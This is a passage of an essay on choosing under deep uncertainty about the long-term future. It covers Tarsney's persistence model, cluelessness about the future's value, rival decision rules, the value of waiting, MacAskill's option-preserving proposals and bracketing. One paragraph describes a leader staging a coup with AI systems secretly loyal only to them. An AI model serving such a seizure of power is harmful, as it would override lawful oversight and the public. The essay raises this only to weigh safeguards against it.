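The more change we expect, the less we can infer from our present situation about where we will end up. If a friend blindfolds you and walks you around for ten minutes, you will probably end up somewhere much like where you started. If she instead puts you on a long flight, you would do better to base your guess about the destination on what places on Earth are generally like.

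A reference class is the set of cases we use as a guide to a new one. The more change someone expects, the broader the class they should use, and each broader class makes the outlook gloomier. Someone in a rich country who expects little change can use life in rich countries. If they expect more, they should consider everyone alive today, half of whom live on less than about $3,500 a year. If they expect still more, they should include everyone who has ever lived, most of whom had a life expectancy of around 30, and eventually other animals, many of which compete for barely enough food.

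Suppose, for illustration, that a life in a rich country is worth 10, a typical human life in history is worth 3, and a typical animal life is worth −1. If we give these cases weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, the expected value of a life is 8.4. If we expect a much larger change and use weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, it falls to 2.4.

This is a useful correction for people who treat their own good fortune as normal. But it isn't obvious that we should use animals as the comparison when the change is larger. Animals live badly mostly because they can't store food, treat disease or plan for a drought, and posthumans could presumably do all of these things. We might instead widen the reference class to societies that became much richer than their predecessors, which would support a more optimistic estimate. We can't tell which class is better, because nobody has observed a sample of posthuman societies.

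The argument also concerns how a particular group will fare, which may differ from how good the whole world will be. Humans could lose their position to machines that have wonderful lives. Perhaps the closest precedent for the transition is our ancestors' separation from other apes. It eventually turned out well for many humans and badly for chimpanzees, which now live in shrinking forests. Whether this precedent is encouraging depends on whether we resemble the early humans or the chimpanzees.

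### How long a difference lasts

Even if we knew that one kind of future was better than another, our efforts to bring it about might have no effect after a few centuries. Tarsney examines this problem for longtermism. He concentrates on attempts to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Their value depends on four things:

- *Importance*: how much better that state is than the alternative.
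- *Tractability*: how much we can raise its probability.
- *Persistence*: how long it would last once we had reached it.
- *Complement persistence*: how long the alternative would have lasted without our help.

A campaign to abolish a cruel custom achieves little in the long run if the custom would have disappeared a decade later anyway, or if it soon comes back.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs in poor countries would produce about 10,000 more years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would very slightly raise the chance that civilization still exists in a thousand years. Tarsney assumes that after that date there is a constant yearly probability, *r*, of an event that cancels the difference the research made. A war or a pathogen might destroy the civilization we had saved. Or, if ours had died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive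 from elsewhere and take its place.

In simplified form, the long-run benefit of the research is

*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *p* is the increase in the chance that civilization survives the first thousand years, *v*(*t*) is the value it produces each year after that, and *e*^(−*rt*) is the probability that nothing has yet cancelled the difference. The last factor works like a discount rate. Future people matter as much as we do in the model, but our influence on whether they exist fades.

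The journal version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* gives a deliberately cautious estimate of *p*, the amount by which spending $1 million raises humanity's chance of survival. Humanity will do about 10¹⁶ hours of work over the next thousand years, and $1 million buys about 20,000 hours. If all that work could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, 20,000 hours of it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

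If humanity stays on Earth and produces the same value *v* every year, the formula becomes *pv*/*r*. If it spreads to other stars at a constant speed, the volume it occupies, and so the value it produces, grows with the cube of time. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives the yearly rates of cancelling events below which the research does more good than the health programs. The last column shows the average wait for such an event at each rate.

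| Assumptions | Research does more good if *r* is below | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity settles other stars | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, with cautious estimates | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, producing 100 times today's value, and *p* is at least one in ten billion | 0.006 | 170 years |

Tarsney thinks 0.000135 is toward the high end of plausible rates, so the research would probably be the better option if humanity settled the stars. A civilization confined to Earth would probably face too much risk to meet the cautious threshold. The results in the bottom two rows differ so much because the more generous assumptions multiply *p* by 5,000 and *v* by 100, which multiplies the threshold by 500,000.

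Uncertainty about these assumptions favors the research. Suppose we assign a probability of one in a thousand to space settlement, one in a thousand to a rate of 0.000001 or less if settlement happens, and one in a million to a civilization that supports 10²⁵ lives around each star. The research then has over a hundred billion times the expected value of the health programs. But nearly all of that value could come from a combination with a probability of about one in a trillion. According to Thornley, Tarsney concludes that the problem of prediction is serious but not fatal for longtermism, provided we are willing to base decisions on such tiny probabilities.

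The model shows when a difference would last long enough to matter, but not whether it would be good, because Tarsney assumes in the example that civilization has positive value. If *v* were negative, saving civilization would do harm, and a lower *r* would increase that harm.

### Preventing extinction when the future's value is unknown

The preprint on axiological cluelessness examines the case for preventing extinction if we don't know whether the future's net value is positive. In the strong form of this ignorance, we know nothing about whether it is, and every utopia is matched by an equally plausible dystopia. The expected value of the long-run future is then zero, however many people it contains. Preventing extinction is still worthwhile, but only because it saves the people alive at the time.

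The preprint works this out for an earlier estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion on health systems to reduce the existential risk from biological catastrophes this century by 1%. The cost of saving a year of life is

*C* / (*NLR*)

where *C* is the total cost, *N* is the expected number of such catastrophes in the century, *L* is the number of life-years that each would destroy, and *R* is the proportional reduction in risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took *L* to be 10¹⁶, nearly all of it in the future. If future lives contribute nothing on average, *L* falls to eight billion people times 50 years each, or 4 × 10¹¹, and each life-year costs 25,000 times as much.

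The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top health charities save a year of life for about $100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie produced six estimates of the risk, and the original calculation gave a cost below $100 per year of life for five of them. Assuming strong cluelessness, the cost is below $100 for only one.

A very small departure from complete ignorance reverses the result. *Axiological Cluelessness* finds that a probability of 50.1% that the future is net positive is enough to make reducing the risk cheaper than GiveWell's charities on most of the estimates. A simpler version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the future contains either 10¹⁶ good life-years, with probability *q*, or 10¹⁶ equally bad ones. Its expected value is

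(2*q* − 1) × 10¹⁶

When *q* is 0.501, the expected value is 2 × 10¹³, which is still fifty times the value of the remaining lives of everyone alive today. Reaching 10¹⁴, the preprint's minimum for an astronomical value, requires a higher *q* if the future is smaller. *q* must be 0.505 if there are 10¹⁶ lives to come and 1 if there are only 10¹⁴.

According to the preprint, if we reject strong cluelessness, the case for preventing extinction is "quite robust" to uncertainty about the future's value. I think this is too optimistic. If *q* were 49.9% instead of 50.1%, the expected value would be −2 × 10¹³, and preventing extinction would do enormous harm in expectation. Someone whose evidence is consistent with any probability from 45% to 55% can't tell whether *q* is above or below 50%. Efforts to prevent futures full of extreme suffering avoid this problem because they are worthwhile whether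 or not the future is good on average.

Strong cluelessness is also hard to justify. It places the midpoint of our expectations exactly at the value of a lifeless world, and it requires all the evidence about aims, trends and reference classes to be either irrelevant or perfectly balanced. MacAskill may be right that this evidence is weak, but weak evidence would be enough to move *q* from 50% to 50.1%. However, threats, neglected side effects and redesigned minds are reasons to lower *q*.

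## Choosing when no ranking is available

Someone can weigh all this evidence and still be unable to say whether the future will be better than the present. In the three-outcome example, the transition was worth anything from −20 to 60, depending on what we assume about the possibilities nobody has thought of, and staying as we are was worth 0. We still have to choose between them, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when all we have is a range.

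### What the main rules recommend

| Rule | Going | Staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the option with the best worst value | −20 | 0 | Stay |
| Take the option with the smallest possible regret | 20 | 60 | Go |
| Take the option with the highest midpoint | 20 | 0 | Go |
| Take any option that is best on some reasonable valuation | Sometimes best | Sometimes best | Either |

Judging by the worst value assumes that we can say what the worst reasonable valuation is, and that no other valuation matters. The rule would favor staying even if the transition's value ranged from −0.01 to a million. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, compare the reasonable probability functions to members of a committee, and object that this rule gives the most pessimistic member too much power. In our example, the rule favors staying only because we fixed the value of staying at 0. When we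 allowed for unforeseen changes in a world without the transition, staying was worth between −20 and 20, so the two options have the same worst value and the rule doesn't choose between them.

Regret is the gap between what you get and the best you could have got. If the transition would be worth −20, the regret from going is 20. If it would be worth 60, the regret from staying is 60. Under the minimax regret rule, you choose the option whose largest regret is smaller, so a missed gain counts as much as a loss of the same size.

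Minimax regret is usually criticized because adding an option that nobody takes can change which option is best under the rule. Suppose there is a second way of making the transition, perhaps through uploading instead of AI, and the values of the two transitions always add up to 40. When one is worth −20, the other is worth 60, so choosing either transition could lead to a regret of 80. The largest regret for staying is still 60, so staying now minimizes the largest regret, although nothing about staying or the original transition has changed. Thornley's argument would exclude staying here, because tossing a coin between the two transitions is worth 20 on every valuation.

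We could avoid this by comparing options two at a time. In comments for Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton says he would look towards a rule of this kind if he were developing Vinding's graded measure. He admits that such a rule can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, but isn't sure this matters.

The midpoint rule is one of a family named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. You choose a degree of optimism, *a*, between 0 and 1, and give the best value weight *a* and the worst value weight 1 − *a*. Going is then worth

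60*a* − 20(1 − *a*) = 80*a* − 20

which is above 0 whenever *a* is more than 1/4. The midpoint rule sets *a* at 1/2, for no very strong reason, but in this example only a fairly pessimistic person would get a different answer.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules ignore everything between the two ends of the range. They imagine two tax policies that do about equally well in extreme economic conditions, although one does much better in moderate conditions. A Hurwicz rule ranks them as roughly equal. The agreement between the midpoint rule and minimax regret also doesn't give us two separate reasons to go. These rules always agree when there are only two options and one has a fixed value, because each option's largest regret is the distance from that value to one end of the range.

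The permissive rule assumes the least, since it doesn't require us to weigh one valuation against another. But Clifton objects that being best on one valuation is weak support for an option, and the rule can allow a series of choices that wastes money. Suppose that going through with the transition includes spending 5 on preparations. A government could permissibly prepare and then permissibly cancel, which leaves everyone at −5 instead of 0. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) adopts a remedy from Rabinowicz, which is to reject in advance any plan that leads to a worse result than another available plan. The government may then go through with the transition or never start, but it may not plan to prepare and cancel.

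### Settling for good enough

Engineers and policy analysts face a milder version of this problem when they plan for climate change or floods. They call it deep uncertainty: they can list plausible futures but can't say how likely each one is, or they know only that they don't know. Many recommend robust satisficing, which *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that will produce it under the widest set of circumstances.

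Robust Decision-Making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000, shows how this works in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert of whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model in which many separate agents decide how much energy to use. They chose 1,611 combinations of plausible values for the uncertain quantities and used them to compare the regret of a tax, a subsidy and both together. Using both could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology became much cheaper at scale or people could learn a lot about it by adopting it.

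Analysts then search for cases in which the favored policy fails, and use them to improve the list of policies. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood walls, where a first round of analysis might lead analysts to consider new arrangements of walls or to examine some futures more closely.

To apply robust satisficing to the transition, we have to decide what counts as good enough. The table gives the share of valuations on which each option is good enough, if we weight all values of the unknown part between −100 and 100 equally.

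| "Good enough" means at least | Staying qualifies on | Going qualifies on |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 0% | 62.5% |

Since staying is worth exactly 0, the choice depends on whether life now is good enough. A contented person will stay and a discontented one will go, even if they agree about everything the future might contain. This is much less of a problem for decisions about flood walls, because nearly everyone wants to prevent flooding.

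The percentages also depend on counting every value of the unknown part equally, which looks like a way of assigning probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad take this worry seriously, because people turn to robust satisficing when they think their evidence doesn't support any particular probabilities. For cases where the range consists of probability functions, they suggest replying that if no single function is correct, a measure of how many functions favor a policy isn't a probability that the policy's supporters are right. They find the worry harder to answer when the range consists of possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

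It isn't obvious why we should settle for good enough instead of choosing the option that is best on the most valuations. By that standard we should go, since going is better than staying on 75% of them. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to voting. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combination of taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If the combination is split into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, each may get 30% of the vote, and the tax wins with 40%. If people can vote for every policy they find acceptable, those who like one version will probably vote for the other too, and the tax no longer wins because of the split. Similarly, we could divide the transition into a hundred slightly different plans, none of which would be best on many valuations, although most would be good enough on most valuations.

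The analogy works only if what counts as "good enough" doesn't depend on which other options are available. In Robust Decision-Making, "good enough" usually means low regret, which does depend on the other options. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, partly because a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe even if it was already too late to prevent it.

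Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm conclusion about robust satisficing. Some other voting method might be better still and need no threshold, and nobody has yet been able to observe how well the approach works over very long periods. Radically transformed futures add another problem, because analysts can simulate only the possibilities they can describe. One might hope that a policy that does well in all the futures we can describe is also more likely to avoid disaster in the others. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but aren't sure they would endorse it.

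### The value of waiting

We may not have to choose yet. Suppose that the unknown part of the future is equally likely to be worth −100 or 100, so that the transition is equally likely to be worth −20 or 60. Going now has an expected value of 20. If we can find out which it is before committing ourselves, we will go in the good case and stay in the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30

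The gain of 10 comes entirely from avoiding the bad case.

Research is rarely conclusive, so suppose that it gives the right answer with probability *a*, whichever case we are in. After a discouraging result, going is worth 60(1 − *a*) − 20*a*, or 60 − 80*a*. That is above 0 unless *a* is more than 0.75. Research that is right 70% of the time is therefore worthless here, because we would go whatever it found. If it is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth

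0.5 × (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 20) = 26

which is still better than going now.

If, as Roden claims, only the transition can reveal the answer, the gain disappears. Blackford's moderate steps might give us some evidence earlier, but that evidence helps only if a small change is a good enough guide to a large one.

Waiting also has drawbacks. While we wait, people die whom the transition might have saved, and someone less careful may go ahead. If each year of delay subtracts 1 from the gain from waiting and the research takes six years, that gain shrinks from 10 to 4. If the research takes more than ten years, we would do better to go ahead now.

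So far we have relied on the two cases being equally likely. If the answer is certain and waiting for it loses no value, we can recommend waiting without any probabilities. Waiting is then worth between 0 and 60, and on every valuation it is at least as good as going now or deciding to stay for good. Even a small loss from waiting changes this. If the loss is 1, waiting is worth 59 where going now would have been worth 60, and −1 where going now would have been worth −20.

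Most people would accept a loss of 1 in the good case to avoid a loss of 19 in the bad one, but without probabilities they need one of the disputed rules to justify that choice. Someone who judges options by their worst possible value would rather never make the transition than lose 1 to find out whether it would be wonderful, which is another reason to doubt that rule.

### Proposals for keeping options open

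MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) lists ways to delay events that might force civilization onto one path. He warns that he hasn't examined the ideas closely and that many could be misguided or even harmful. The proposals differ a good deal in cost and in whether they would leave later generations able to choose.

One proposal is to delay decisions about who owns resources in space. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so the first claims to them could shape the future for a very long time. MacAskill suggests that new treaties could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. A limit on using resources within the solar system could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Delay seems to have little downside, since nobody can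 yet settle another star system, and people would have time to learn a great deal before the decision mattered. The obstacle is that governments hardly discuss the question, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely in the next few decades.

Another proposal is that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. MacAskill suggests about 20 years, or a period measured by the amount of computation done, which would make sense if AI caused decades' worth of change in a few months. Countries created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States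 to join.

An agreement's expiry date keeps options open only if people can still refuse to renew it, and if having no agreement would be tolerable. When a ban on claiming asteroids lapses, for example, the most powerful country might take them.

MacAskill therefore also wants to prevent autocracy after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do most of what human minds can do. He worries that a leader could stage a coup with AI systems loyal only to them, perhaps secretly. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could buy military AI from several suppliers. Nobody needs to know what the best future is like to take these measures, which protect later generations' ability to act on what they learn. He also considers ways for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, but some might speed up an arms race.

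Slowing the intelligence explosion would allow more time for many decisions at once, but it is probably the hardest proposal to carry out. The United States and China might each fear that the other would race ahead. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful, because current leaders would have a lot to lose in an economy that doubled every six months, and because spies would probably notice if either country broke an agreement.

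One of his methods is to give a single country a large enough lead that it can pause without falling behind. He recognizes that this could concentrate enormous power in one place, which the measures against autocracy are supposed to prevent. He prefers plans in which several companies share power within the leading country, a coalition of democracies leads, or the whole world takes part. If none of these is achievable, building a lead to keep options open could close off more options than it preserves.

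### Bracketing

Bracketing, or setting aside whatever we are clueless about, is another way to choose. Kollin and colleagues illustrate it with Mogensen's example of choosing between a charity that provides bed nets against malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. In their model, the nets are worth 10 to one child and the wish is worth 1 to another. The rest of the future is worth 50, or −100 if people run out of resources. The probability of running out is 0.3 if we pay for the wish, but could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if we pay for the nets, because saving lives has complicated effects on population.

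Paying for the wish is worth 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. Paying for the nets is worth anything from −60 to 15, so we can't say which is better overall. If we set aside the rest of the future, paying for the nets is better, because it is worth 10 and paying for the wish is worth 1.

The version that Kollin and colleagues prefer works like this:

1. Divide the consequences among beneficiaries, such as individual people or regions of space and time.
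2. Find every group of beneficiaries for which we can compare the two acts, because the reasonable probability functions don't disagree about which gives the group more in total.
3. Discard any group that is part of a larger group of this kind.
4. Choose an act if at least one of the remaining groups favors it and none favors the other. If the groups conflict, there is no verdict.

A simpler version sets aside each *individual* about whom we are clueless and adds up the effects on everyone else, but it can lead us to choose an act that is certain to do less good. Suppose one act gives 1 to Ann and 10 to either Bob or Cat, depending on an event whose probability could be anything. The other act gives nothing to Ann and 20 to whichever of Bob and Cat would get nothing from the first. The second act always does more good, with a total of 20 rather than 11. But we are clueless about which act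 is better for Bob and which is better for Cat, so only Ann counts, and the simpler version favors the first act. Kollin and colleagues reject it for this reason.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the result on the grounds that Ann could complain if we chose the second act, while neither Bob nor Cat has a clear complaint against the first. This is a coherent view about what we owe to individuals, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know which future contains more good.

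The main difficulty for both versions is how to divide up the consequences. Dividing them by person seems natural, since people are the ones whose lives go well or badly. But DiGiovanni says in Aldred and Tremlett's post that bed nets seem to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we are clueless about the balance. Mogensen adds there that the result can depend on how we pick people out. If we call whoever would receive the 20 "Twiggy", then Twiggy is certain to be worse off under the first act, and her complaint is as strong as any. Dividing the consequences by region of space and time avoids some of these problems, and Kollin and colleagues suggest it may suit the long-term future better, but nothing can be good or bad *for* a region.

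Bracketing also doesn't let us cross out the "anything else" row in the three-outcome example, because it sets aside beneficiaries and that row is a possible outcome. A posthuman who would thrive in the good future might suffer in one that nobody has thought of. We would probably be clueless about how she would fare, so we would have to leave her out altogether. The choice might then depend only on people alive today, provided we could tell how the transition would affect them. Bracketing could give us a reason to go or to stay, but only by ignoring nearly everyone who would live in the future we are trying to judge.

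It can also rank options in a circle. In this example from Kollin and colleagues, the first number in each pair is Ann's well-being and the second is Bob's. The event can again have any probability.

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

We are clueless about whether A or B is better for Bob, so we choose A because it is better for Ann. For the same reason, we choose B over C. But Bob clearly gains more from having C instead of A than Ann loses, so we choose C over A. Someone who followed these rankings one step at a time could end up exchanging A for a slightly worse version of A. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by adapting Rabinowicz's remedy, so that the person rejects whole plans that end in such a loss.

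They are less sure what to do when people can gather information that would change which consequences they are clueless about. They concede that their approach may not always recommend gathering it, even when that seems obviously right. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to postpone the transition, because the case for waiting depends on what we could learn in the meantime.
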